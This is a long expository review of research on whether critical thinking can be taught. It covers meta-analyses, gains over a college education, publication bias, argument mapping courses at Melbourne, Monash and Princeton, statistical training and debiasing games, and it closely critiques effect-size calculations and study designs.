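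One of Clearing House Unterricht's examples shows how close a test can be to the lessons. Kaberman and Dori (2009) studied more than 900 Israeli chemistry students in their last year of school. Some first received short training in classifying and constructing questions. At the end, all the students wrote critical questions about cases such as a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice, and those with the training did much better. They had learned to ask better questions about a text, which is a useful skill, but the test measured the same skill they had been taught.

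Measuring what mentoring contributes would require randomly assigning mentors to half the students in a single course and giving everyone the same test. Meta-analysts can suggest which experiments of this kind to run. For graduate students and other adults, the groups most like researchers in training, the average effect in the 2015 meta-analysis was only 0.21. That average is based on 17 effects, and if they vary as much as those in the 2008 meta-analysis, its margin of error includes zero.

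### Gains over a whole college education

Students may also become better reasoners without any special course. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) pooled studies of how much students' critical thinking improves during college. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), it used 71 reports from 48 years and estimated that four years of college would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, an effect size of about 0.58. Dispositions such as open-mindedness also improved substantially.

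They also concluded that efforts to improve critical thinking across a college's or programme's whole curriculum do not necessarily add to long-term gains. They tested this with nursing students, whose programmes treat critical thinking as a skill they must develop, and found that they gained no more than other students. Huber concluded that time spent on critical thinking leaves less time for reading, writing, mathematics and technical skills.

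This is hard to reconcile with the earlier averages. In the 2015 data, a one-semester course had an average effect of 0.27. If students kept that advantage and also made the ordinary gains of college, they would finish about 0.85 standard deviations above where they began, at the 80th percentile. Several things could explain why a whole curriculum adds no visible gain. The early advantage may fade, or other students may catch up as their ordinary courses teach them the same things. A course may also raise scores by teaching what the test covers, while a four-year curriculum isn't designed around a particular test.

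Colleges may also have made only half-hearted efforts to teach critical thinking. In the 2008 meta-analysis, effects were largest where instructors had special training in teaching critical thinking and smallest where a course merely listed it among its aims. A college can add "critical thinking" to every syllabus without changing much of what happens in class. Huber and Kuncel's finding is therefore stronger evidence against broad curricular emphasis than against a well-designed course.

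### Why estimates of college gains differ

*Limited Learning on College Campuses* (Arum and Roksa, 2011), which summarises and extends their book *Academically Adrift*, gives a gloomier account. The two sociologists followed more than 3,000 students at 29 American colleges from 2005 to 2009. The students took the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA), which gave them 90 minutes to write a response to a practical problem using documents such as memos and newspaper articles. Their scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in two years and 0.47 in four. The four-year gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 68th.

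| Estimate | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and Kuncel | Pooled studies, four years | About 0.58 |
| Arum and Roksa | Same students over four years, written CLA task | 0.47 |
| Wabash College study, reported by Arum and Roksa | Multiple-choice test, four years | 0.44 |
| Council for Aid to Education | Different freshmen and seniors, CLA | 0.73 |
| Pascarella and Terenzini, for the 1980s | Seniors against freshmen | 1.0 |

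The format of the test seems to matter little here, since a written task and a multiple-choice test gave almost the same result. Which students took it may matter more. The Council for Aid to Education, which produces the CLA, arrived at its figure of 0.73 by comparing freshmen with seniors at more than 1,300 institutions, without following the same students over time. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, reported the figure and Arum's objection to it. Weaker students are more likely to have left by senior year, which can make the gain look larger than it is. If 30 percent of freshmen dropped out, and they had entered half a standard deviation below the freshman average, those who stayed would have entered 0.21 above it, and a true gain of 0.47 would look like 0.68. The council's president replied that studies by his organisation and others had found that it did not matter whether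 researchers compared different students or followed the same ones.

Gains may also vary by decade. Huber and Kuncel found that gains had shrunk over the period they covered. They suggested that students may now arrive with more of these skills, or that more students may arrive unprepared to learn them. Neither explanation would mean that teaching had got worse. More recent figures are also modest. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) reports, from OECD data, that 58 percent of entering students scored in the two lowest levels of a critical thinking test, compared with 47 percent of those about to leave. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

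Arum and Roksa's best-known figure, that 45 percent of students showed no significant improvement in two years, is a mistake. Lane and Oswald, in *A Central Conclusion in Academically Adrift is Faulty*, found that Arum and Roksa had judged each student's gain by the standard error of the average gain, which shrinks as a study grows. Suppose individual gains had a standard deviation of 1. With 3,000 students, the standard error of the average is 1/√3,000 = 0.018, so anyone who gained more than about 0.04 would count as significantly improved. With an average gain of 0.18, roughly 56 percent of students would exceed that threshold, close to the 55 percent in the book. The correct threshold for one person is about 1.96, which only about 4 percent would exceed. A single student's two scores are too noisy to show much either way. The mistake doesn't affect the average gain of 0.18.

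None of the estimates in the table isolates the effect of college, because people may become better reasoners between 18 and 22 whether or not they attend. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a blogger's review of the evidence, describes a study in which the education researcher Ernest Pascarella compared 30 college students with 17 similar people who had not enrolled. After a year the students were ahead by 0.44, but with so few people the margin of error runs from about −0.15 to 1.03.

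### Missing studies

Researchers are more likely to write up a course that worked, and journals are more likely to accept the paper. This publication bias can inflate a pooled average even if every published study is sound. Abrami and colleagues checked for it in 2008 by calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect would reduce their average to a trivial 0.10. Their 161 effect sizes averaged 0.341, so it would take 161 × (0.341 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 388 such studies. They also calculated that it would take 30,539 to make the average statistically insignificant, and concluded that there was little if any publication bias.

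These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because they show how many hidden studies would be needed, not how many exist. They also depend on the hidden studies having an average effect of exactly zero. If that average were −0.10, half as many studies would be enough.

A better check is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so under publication bias, the small studies that get published tend to be those with large effects. In the invented example at the start, the effects rise steadily with the standard error. A line through the three points gives an effect of about zero at a standard error of zero, which suggests that a perfectly precise study would find no effect. Such corrections can go too far, because a small course may really work better, for example by giving each student more attention.

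The 2008 data show a hint of this pattern. Leaving out eight outlying effects, all from large studies, raised the average by 23 percent, to about 0.42. Publication bias would explain this, but so would the difficulty of teaching a large programme well. The fail-safe numbers provide no corrected average, so 0.34 may be too high by an unknown amount.

### The quality of recent studies

Newer studies have not resolved this. In *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, Schoute and Alexander (2025) examined 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023. They planned to pool the results, but too few papers reported the necessary statistics. Only four studies were randomized experiments, and eight of the quasi-experiments had no comparison group.

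More than half of the studies measured critical thinking only through students' self-reports. Of the results based on self-reports, 24 of 30 were positive, compared with 11 of 17 based on tests that required students to show their reasoning. Fourteen studies set out to improve students' ability but measured their dispositions or motivation, so a student who came to like the idea of thinking critically could be counted as better at it.

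Some of the analyses were also lenient. One team ran separate significance tests on eight subscales of the CCTST and declared its course effective because two subscales had changed. If a course has no effect and the eight tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Schoute and Alexander initially accepted each paper's own conclusion about whether its course worked, and 37 of the 45 papers reported some success. Counted this way, explicit teaching succeeded in 9 of 11 studies and implicit teaching in 26 of 32, almost the same proportion, which made it hard to tell good methods from bad.

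Reviews of school teaching have similar problems. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* (2025) is an overview of 326 systematic reviews. Of these, 93 percent had not assessed the risk of bias in the studies they covered. None had assessed whether apparent differences between subgroups were credible, which is necessary before concluding that mentoring or dialogue works better. The group that wrote the overview, which included Margaret Kaseje and Andrew Oxman, was developing lessons on how to judge health claims. For the 37 strategies most relevant to those lessons, it rated the certainty of the evidence between very low and moderate.

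Very large average effects in meta-analyses of critical thinking courses are suspect. An effect size of 1 would put the average trained student ahead of 84 percent of untrained ones, a larger gain than Huber and Kuncel estimate for four years of college. When a meta-analysis reports an average above 1, the first thing to check is how it calculated effect sizes for classes without a comparison group. Dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of students' gains, instead of the standard deviation of their scores, can turn a gain of half a standard deviation into an effect size above 1. Tests written by the teachers can inflate the figure further.

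### How long gains last

Most of these studies test students when the course ends, so they don't show whether students still reason better a year later. Riesenmy and colleagues' study of 70 children is a partial exception. They tested one group of trained children immediately, another after four weeks and a third after eight, and all three did better than untrained children. Eight weeks is longer than most experimenters wait, but anyone planning a training programme for researchers would want to know whether the gains last for years.

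Studies of college also lack long-term follow-up. In a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander found no study that had tested people even a year after they left college. He guessed that their gains in critical thinking would disappear, as the head start children get from preschool often does by third grade.

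## Comparisons of students before and after argument mapping courses

Teachers of argument mapping have reported some of the largest gains of any critical thinking course, often more than twice the pooled averages. Their students spend much of the term drawing arguments as diagrams. Textbooks have used such diagrams since at least the 1950s, but usually as one exercise among many, because large diagrams are tedious to redraw by hand. Around 2000, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others at the University of Melbourne built a course around software that made redrawing easy. Most studies of these courses test one class at the start and end of a term, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the gain came from the course, and how much of that came from the diagrams.

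### One argument as a map

Suppose a letter to a newspaper reads: "The council should close Mill Street to cars. That would make the walk to school safer, and the council promised it before the election. But the shops there would lose customers who drive." In words, a map of it might look like this:

- Conclusion: The council should close Mill Street to cars.
  - Reason 1
    - Closing Mill Street to cars would make the walk to school safer.
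    - Unstated: The council should make the walk to school safer if the cost is acceptable.
    - Unstated: The cost of closing Mill Street to cars is acceptable.
      - Objection: Shops on Mill Street would lose customers who drive.
  - Reason 2
    - The council promised to close Mill Street to cars.
    - Unstated: The council should keep its promises.

*Using computer-assisted argument mapping to teach reasoning* (Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, 2018) describes software that puts each claim in its own box, with a green area around the premises of one reason and a red area around an objection.

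The three claims under Reason 1 are co-premises, which support the conclusion only together. If the shops would lose an unacceptable amount of trade, the third premise is false and Reason 1 fails, even though the walk to school would still be safer. Reason 2 is independent, so it still supports the conclusion. The map shows that the lost trade is an objection only to the third premise, which the writer never stated, though someone reading the letter quickly might take it as an objection to the whole proposal.

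Twardy writes in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that the most common mistake is confusing co-premises with independent reasons. A student who draws the first two claims of Reason 1 as separate reasons implies that either could support the conclusion on its own. Twardy taught two rules for catching such errors, both devised by his colleague Neil Thomason. The Rabbit Rule is that every important term in the conclusion must appear somewhere in each reason, since you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits. The letter's claim about safety doesn't mention what the council should do, so a premise must be missing. The Holding Hands rule is that every important term in a premise must also appear in a co-premise or the conclusion.

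An argument can pass both checks and still be bad, for example if a word changes meaning halfway through. Students also tend to fill gaps with premises that are too strong. "The council should do anything that makes the walk to school safer" would satisfy the rules, but few people believe it, and the letter's writer probably doesn't either.

### What a course involves

In the most common exercise, students read a short text and map its argument. They may also map an argument of their own before writing an essay, or turn a finished map into prose. Mapping is harder than it sounds. Twardy, a trained philosopher, took over an hour to map a passage by David Hume that he thought he understood well.

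*Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes a twelve-week course at Monash University, also in Melbourne, with a one-hour lecture and a two-hour tutorial each week. Students began by telling arguments apart from other passages, then picked out conclusions, mapped simple and then complex arguments, chose missing assumptions from a list, and identified fallacies. In the mapping exercises, they highlighted part of a text and clicked a button to label it, for example as a premise or the conclusion. The program immediately showed a tick or a cross.

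A cross doesn't explain what went wrong, though language models could now help with that. Even this much feedback is hard to provide by hand. Twardy's students handed in about six problems every three weeks, and the staff had time to mark only two of them. Students in other classes at Melbourne compared their maps with model answers, but an argument often has more than one correct map, so they couldn't always tell whether a difference was a mistake.

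### The Melbourne studies and a replication

Van Gelder theorized that people get better at reasoning the same way they get better at chess or the piano, through a great deal of deliberate practice. He thought students should work through gradually harder exercises, aiming to improve, with guidance and feedback. In an early report, *How to Improve Critical Thinking Using Educational Technology*, he wrote that his students appeared to make dramatic gains.

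Butchart and colleagues put those gains at 0.80 to 0.89 standard deviations on the CCTST over a twelve-week semester, or about four more correct answers out of 34. The standard deviations are those of students' raw scores, not of their gains. For comparison, students at California State University, Fullerton gained 0.32 in a critical thinking course and 0.14 in an introductory philosophy course.

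The mapping software logged an average of ten hours of practice per student. Students who practised longer gained more, with a correlation of .31. This gives some support to van Gelder's theory, but differences in practice account for only about a tenth of the variation in gains (.31² = .096). Those who practised more may also have been more motivated.

Twardy, then at Monash, suspected that the results owed a lot to van Gelder's enthusiasm. Van Gelder also wanted to know whether they did, so Twardy took over the lectures to about 135 students, although he had little teaching experience and none with the method. He thought he taught the first half poorly, but the class still gained 0.72.

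So the course doesn't seem to need its founder as lecturer. But the replication was not fully independent, because van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups and the course followed his method. Twardy attributes the gains to the maps, because other critical thinking courses also offer practice and structure. However, he had no class that did the same amount of practice without maps. He also had no comparison group, so the 0.72 includes whatever students would have gained without the course.

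### Five versions of one course at Monash

Researchers at Monash University came closer to a controlled comparison. Between 2004 and 2006 they taught five versions of a course, one per semester, with much the same syllabus. *The Monash Critical Thinking Study* (2013) also reports some classes' results on a second test, the critical thinking section of Australia's Graduate Skills Assessment (GSA).

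| Version of the course | Students | Gain on CCTST | Gain on GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 | No data |
| Mapping without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Exercises in considering opposing evidence | 49 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Peer Instruction | 40 | 0.40 | No data |

Students who used mapping with automatic feedback did best on the CCTST, but their lead over students in the standard course was 0.26, with a margin of error of about 0.35, so it could be chance. Students who used mapping without the feedback did no better than those in the standard course on the CCTST and worse on the GSA, though the GSA difference could also be chance. The students were not randomly assigned to the versions of the course.

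Peer Instruction did almost as well as the best mapping course without using any maps. In this method, the lecturer asks a multiple-choice question and students vote. If they disagree, they spend a minute or two trying to persuade a neighbour, then vote again. Butchart and colleagues take this result as a sign that teaching better may help as much as using a technique designed to teach critical thinking.

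The homework included LSAT questions in every version shown except perhaps Peer Instruction, so some of the gain on the CCTST may be near transfer from the homework rather than an effect of the tutorials.

In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, Van Gelder (2006) complains that outsiders who test the Melbourne method leave out a crucial ingredient, usually the large amount of practice, and then get weaker results. This fits the Monash class with automatic feedback, which spent five to seven hours on mapping exercises. It fits the other mapping class less well, because those students practised about as long as the Melbourne students but gained only 0.22. They used the same software as Melbourne for an hour in each weekly tutorial, about ten hours over the semester, and again for homework. Van Gelder could reply that his second ingredient, the quality of the practice,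 was missing. Testing that would require defining good practice before seeing which courses work.

Much shorter training has also produced a small gain. In *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping* (Carrington, Chen and colleagues, 2011), an expert taught marketing students about mapping for 50 minutes, and the students then used maps in their ordinary weekly classes. Their average CCTST score rose from 23.40 to 24.44, an effect size of about 0.24. Only 25 of the 182 students took both tests. These 25 were volunteers, and the study had no comparison group.

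### Pooling 26 studies

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The weighted average gain was an effect size of about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses, where mapping was the main activity, there was plenty of homework and the instructors were skilled mappers. Many of the studies were unpublished, which reduces the risk of publication bias but makes them harder for others to check.

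To estimate what students would have gained anyway, he used a meta-analysis by Claudia Alvarez, which put the gain from an ordinary semester at university at about 0.11. Subtracting this leaves roughly 0.6 for mapping courses overall and 0.7 for the intensive ones. The subtraction is reasonable, but the 0.11 comes from other students at other universities and doesn't account for any extra motivation among students who choose a course in reasoning.

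Van Gelder then compared his result with the average of 0.34 that Abrami and colleagues found in 2008 for critical thinking courses in general, and concluded that mapping is substantially more effective. The raw figures are not like with like. His 0.7 is a gain from one test to the next, while most of the effects behind the 0.34 are differences between a trained group and a comparison group, with ordinary growth already taken out. There are two ways to make the comparison fairer:

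| Comparison | Mapping courses | Other courses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary growth taken out of both | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Before-and-after gains for both | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The 0.30 in the last row is van Gelder's earlier estimate for one-semester critical thinking courses, which Butchart and colleagues report. Mapping does better either way, so the mismatch doesn't overturn his conclusion. But the courses also differ in other ways. Abrami's collection includes primary school pupils and courses in which critical thinking was only one of several aims. Teachers who adopt a new method may also put in more effort than those who have taught the standard course for years.

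Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomized trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli later tested Italian students three times over four days of training, again without a comparison group.

Carrington and colleagues describe one controlled study of mapping, by Maralee Harrell. She compared 68 introductory philosophy students who learned to map with 62 who didn't. The mappers scored higher at the end, but their gains were not significantly larger. Harrell then divided the students by their initial scores and concluded that mapping helped those who had started with low scores. She may be right, but a subgroup difference found after the full comparison showed no significant difference in gains could easily be due to chance.

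### The Princeton seminar

The strongest study of a mapping course is *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). At Princeton University, 105 first-year students took a twelve-week seminar between 2013 and 2017, in seven classes of fifteen. They worked in groups of two or three, mapping excerpts from philosophy papers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". Three instructors went round the room helping, but seldom explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the arguments themselves.

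Each week the students also mapped new texts as homework. They showed drafts to the instructors, revised them, and received detailed written comments on the finished maps. For the first four weeks the exercises were partly completed maps, with less filled in each time. Students were supposed to practise for at least ten hours a week in and out of class.

The comparison group was 56 other Princeton first-years. The researchers mainly recruited students who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't because it was full, which should reduce the difference in motivation. Both groups took an LSAT Logical Reasoning test at the beginning and end of the semester. Half the students took form A first and half took form B, so a difference in difficulty between the forms could not bias the result.

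| | Seminar | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 105 | 56 |
| Average correct on the first test | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| Average gain | 2.6 | 0.48 |

Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71. They seem to have divided the 2.12-question difference by the spread of students' gains, which is about 2.9 questions when pooled across the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores on the first test, 4.1, gives 2.12 / 4.1 = 0.52, which is the better figure to compare with other studies.

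The comparison students also started 1.5 questions ahead, and in this study students gained about 0.4 questions less, on average, for each additional correct answer on the first test. The head start therefore accounts for about 0.6 of the seminar's 2.12-question advantage. After this adjustment the advantage was 1.5 questions, or 1.5 / 4.1 = 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.57.

The better figure depends on why the comparison group started ahead. If its students were lucky on the first test, their scores would tend to fall on the second, making the seminar look more effective than it was, and 0.37 is closer to the truth. If they really were better at such questions, the adjustment may remove too much. An estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 seems fair. This is a substantial gain on a well-made test whose questions looked very different from the seminar's exercises.

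Students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. After a semester with the instructors, the seminar students may also have tried harder on the second test than the comparison group, who were paid $20 to take part. The comparison group had no training in analysing arguments, so the result shows that the seminar worked better than Princeton's ordinary courses, but not whether it would work better than another course in reasoning.

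Cullen and colleagues also compared students' essays. Writing essays is closer to what researchers do than answering multiple-choice questions. In one semester, students in the seminar and in a large introductory philosophy lecture course had the same readings and essay topics for one unit. A grader scored all 15 seminar essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course, without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing.

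| Score out of 9 | Seminar essays | Lecture course essays |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy in presenting arguments | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of arguments | 7.5 | 5.8 |

The combined effect size was 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays, the margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1.48. Nobody had collected essays at the start of the semester, so some of the difference may have existed before the seminar. The seminar students had also spent hours every week on close reading with individual help. But even if mapping helped mainly by making students read more carefully, the result suggests the benefit extended to ordinary academic writing.

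### Smaller gains on the LSAT than on the CCTST

Cullen and colleagues cite a 2013 report by Neil Thomason and colleagues to IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Students in that work took both the LSAT questions and the CCTST, and the effect sizes on the LSAT questions were a third as large. *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (van der Brugge, 2018) reviews what is probably the same project. In 2011 and 2012, a team at Melbourne tried to raise critical thinking scores dramatically by combining argument mapping with other proven teaching techniques, with mixed results.

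If the same ratio held for all mapping courses, van Gelder's average gain of 0.7, which comes largely from CCTST studies, would correspond to a gain of about 0.23 on the LSAT. The Princeton students gained 2.6 / 4.1 = 0.63 on the LSAT before subtracting the comparison group's gain, so the ratio could hold generally only if their seminar was much better than a typical mapping course. That is possible, since they had about 120 hours of practice, small classes and a lot of individual feedback.

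Nobody knows why the two tests disagree. Cullen and colleagues suspect the low quality of the CCTST, but its low reliability would make the gap harder to explain, not easier. Random error spreads scores out, which makes effect sizes smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If reliability is .70 for the CCTST and .80 for the LSAT section, the same true improvement should look about 6 percent smaller on the CCTST.

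A more likely explanation, which they also raise, is that the two forms of the CCTST share some questions, either word for word or with trivial changes. A student who sees a question again may remember it, or may have thought about it since, and will then seem to reason better. The CCTST may also test more of the skills that mapping courses teach. Twardy disagreed, pointing out that its questions look nothing like the exercises in his class. A typical CCTST question gives a rule about who eats out when Mark is late for dinner and asks what must be true.

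Researchers could test the first explanation by giving both tests twice to students who take no course. If their CCTST scores rose much more than their LSAT scores, practice with repeated questions would explain at least part of the gap. Until someone runs this study, a gain on the LSAT is better evidence of improved reasoning than a gain of the same size on the CCTST.

### Diagram, practice or feedback

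A mapping course combines diagrams with many hours of practice, a teacher's comments and, in some cases, working in pairs. Comparing students who took such a course with students who had no training can't separate the effects of these elements. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the Princeton seminar. It also applies to *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, a trial by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012). They assigned 74 psychology students in Galway, Ireland, to an online mapping course or to no instruction, and tested them with the Halpern assessment. The mapping students gained more, but another course with as much practice might have worked just as well.

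An earlier Galway trial, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, was a better test of the diagram itself. One group of psychology students learned critical thinking through maps, another learned it through hierarchical outlines, in which indented lines show which claims support which, and a third had no training. The two courses lasted six weeks, with two hours of class a week, and used the same recorded lectures and similar exercises, so they differed mainly in how they presented arguments. *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* covers students' reflective judgment up to six months later.

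The trial did not show that mapping works better than outlining, and it was too small to show that they work equally well. Of 134 students who started, 81 finished. If the three groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them involves 54 students and has a standard error of 2/√54 = 0.27 standard deviations. Any difference smaller than about 0.5 could be chance, and most whole courses have smaller effects than that. A trial would need almost 800 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between maps and outlines.

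Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012) also ran a series of shorter experiments comparing maps with outlines, summaries and plain text as ways of studying an argument. Students remembered arguments better from maps than from plain text, at least immediately afterwards, but maps had no clear advantage over outlines, and the first experiments found no benefit for comprehension. The students had less than an hour of training in maps and were far more used to reading prose, so these results may underestimate how much maps help people with more practice.

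If diagrams do have an advantage, there are several possible explanations. Davies and colleagues suggest that people process words and pictures together better than words alone, and that a diagram saves readers from having to hold a complex argument in mind. Outlines would also help with this to some extent. Both formats make students decide what each claim supports, which they can avoid doing when they read or write prose.

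The evidence about feedback and practice is also weak. At Monash, students who mapped with automatic feedback gained 0.45 and those who mapped without it gained 0.22, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The two courses also used different software. Students in Van Gelder's intensive courses gained more than students in the other courses, but they had more skilled teachers as well as more practice.

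Van der Brugge, who also worked on the Princeton study, thinks maps probably work by helping teachers teach. An example from one of Twardy's other classes shows how they could do this. His third-year students were mapping a text about a 1930s experiment in which the sociologist Richard LaPiere visited about 250 American hotels and restaurants with two Chinese friends. All but one of the businesses served them. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese customers, almost all that replied said no. The text presented this result as evidence for a theory that people often act against their stated beliefs.

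Most of the students drew the theory as a reason to believe the result, when the result was the evidence for the theory. They had taken "reason" to mean an explanation rather than evidence. In an essay, they could have written "because" without making clear which they meant, but the map had to show which claim supported which. Twardy could see the mistake and explain it, and most of the students got it right within another map or two. If this is the main way maps help, students working alone with mapping software would miss much of the benefit unless the software could detect and explain such mistakes.

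## Randomized training of adults in statistics, debiasing and forecasting

Students in argument mapping courses had usually chosen to enroll, and they knew when they were being tested. Some experiments with adults avoid one or both of these problems. The experimenters taught one rule or a short list of rules, often in under an hour, and most randomly assigned who got which training. A few then measured judgments that had no obvious connection to the lesson, such as a decision in a business case.

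### The law of large numbers

According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) examined whether people who learned this rule would use it on everyday problems. In one problem, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. In a good answer, the participant points out that a couple of minutes is a tiny sample compared with years of play.

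The first experiment had 347 participants, about two thirds of them adults and the rest high school students. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in groups of four to six. Some participants read four pages about sampling and watched the experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, some read three worked examples, and some did both in about 25 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems where the law of large numbers applied, and a coder who didn't know which training they had received judged the answers.

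| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 25% |
| Description and urn | 56% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 35% |
| Description, urn and examples | 64% | 46% |

The full training doubled the share of good answers. The one-sentence definition had almost no effect, so merely mentioning the law doesn't explain the gain. Trained people also didn't apply the law everywhere. On three problems with large samples, about 16 percent of them wrongly objected that the sample was too small, compared with 10 percent of untrained people. On four similar problems, training made little or no difference.

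A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, tested whether training on one type of problem improved reasoning on others. Each trained group saw examples of only one type: random devices such as lotteries, measurable results such as sports scores, or personal impressions such as whether someone would like a college. Trained students used statistical reasoning in 72 to 81 percent of their answers, compared with 53 percent for untrained students. The trained students improved about as much on the types they hadn't studied as on the one they had.

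This is much better transfer than Gick and Holyoak found with the fortress story, and it supports the generalists. But the test came straight after the lesson, and trained participants read in its instructions that the law might help with many of the problems. Like participants who were given the hint in the radiation experiments, they didn't have to notice for themselves that the law was relevant.

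Fong and Nisbett later tested some participants two weeks after training. Training on one type of problem still helped with another, though less than it had immediately. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accept that the gain was statistically significant but point out that most college students still failed to apply the law of large numbers after training. In three other experiments, researchers taught the law in ordinary classrooms to 276 students, from middle school to university, and again found gains across different topics.

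Fong and colleagues also ran a test without any hint. They picked 193 male students at random from the class list of a statistics course at the University of Michigan. An interviewer phoned half of them in the first week of the semester and the other half in the last week, saying she was conducting a survey of students' opinions on sports. None of the students said they suspected a connection to the course.

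One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best new player of the season, usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that the winner was probably lucky as well as good, and his luck is unlikely to repeat. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 to 37 percent. It rose from 50 to 70 percent on a question about unusually high batting averages early in the season. The course made no difference on two other questions.

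Test practice can't explain these gains, because different students answered each time. Other things the students learned that semester might explain them, because the study randomized when students were called, not whether they took statistics. Even at the end of the course, only about 14 percent of students explained the rookie's decline well, up from about 2 percent at the start. These figures are the share of answers that were statistical multiplied by the share of those that were good.

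### Two years of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues studied much longer training, but without random assignment. They tested Michigan graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. Altogether, 206 students took both tests.

The questions covered statistics and research methods, conditional rules like those in Wason's card task, and short verbal arguments. In one methods question, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 percent fall in crime. The strongest evidence against the mayor's claim is that crime fell by 18 percent in the two nearest cities of similar size. As in the library example, the claim lacks a comparison.

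Psychology students improved greatly on statistics and methods, and medical students improved too, but law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. All groups except the chemistry students improved on conditional rules. The pattern fits what each field teaches. Psychology students learn about sampling and control groups, medical students have to interpret uncertain tests, and law students practise applying permissions and obligations. Chemistry students rarely need these skills in their first two years.

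At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Lehman and colleagues compared first-year students with different students in their third year. These are the average percentages of correct answers, adjusted for admission scores:

| Field | Statistics and methods, first year | Third year | Conditional rules, first year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social science branches | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
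| Psychology, natural science branches | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The split within psychology is tentative. The natural science branches had only eight first-year and nine third-year students, and Lehman and colleagues separated the branches only after finding that psychology students gained less than those at Michigan.

Selection is a bigger concern, because people who choose psychology may find statistics easier to learn, or more interesting, than people who choose law. Practice with the test is a less likely explanation, because 129 medical students who took it twice within about six weeks did no better the second time on any of the three kinds of reasoning of interest. Randomly assigning people to two years of graduate school is hardly possible, so this may be close to the best available evidence on long immersion in a field.

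The verbal questions, which required students to recognise arguments, evaluate evidence and spot analogies, were the part of the test most like LSAT Logical Reasoning. At Michigan, the four groups' scores on these questions rose by only 4 to 14 percent. Only the medical students' gain was statistically significant, even though the law students had spent two years studying arguments.

### Games and videos against bias

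A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction. Someone with confirmation bias, for example, looks mainly for evidence that would support what they already believe. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two ways of reducing bias. One was a 30-minute video that defined three biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies. The other was a detective game of about an hour, in which players had chances to commit the same biases, got feedback on how biased their choices had been, and did practice problems.

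In the first experiment, 243 adults completed the training and 196 took a follow-up test eight weeks later. The training covered the belief that one is less biased than other people, the habit of explaining behaviour by character when circumstances would explain it, and confirmation bias. The second experiment had 238 participants, of whom 192 took a follow-up test after twelve weeks. It covered three other biases, including anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first number one sees.

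| Experiment and training | Fall in bias score right after training | Fall at follow-up | Reported effect size at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, game | 46% | 35% | 1.11 |
| First, video | 19% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Second, game | 32% | 24% | 1.16 |
| Second, video | 26% | 19% | 1.07 |

The two videos reduced bias by almost the same percentage at follow-up, but their effect sizes were 0.66 and 1.07, probably because Morewedge and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of people's changes. Their result for the parts of confirmation bias that the game taught fits this method, since a t statistic of 9.81 for 160 people gives 9.81 / √160 = 0.78, the effect size they report. These figures are therefore not comparable with the d from a study that compares trained and untrained groups.

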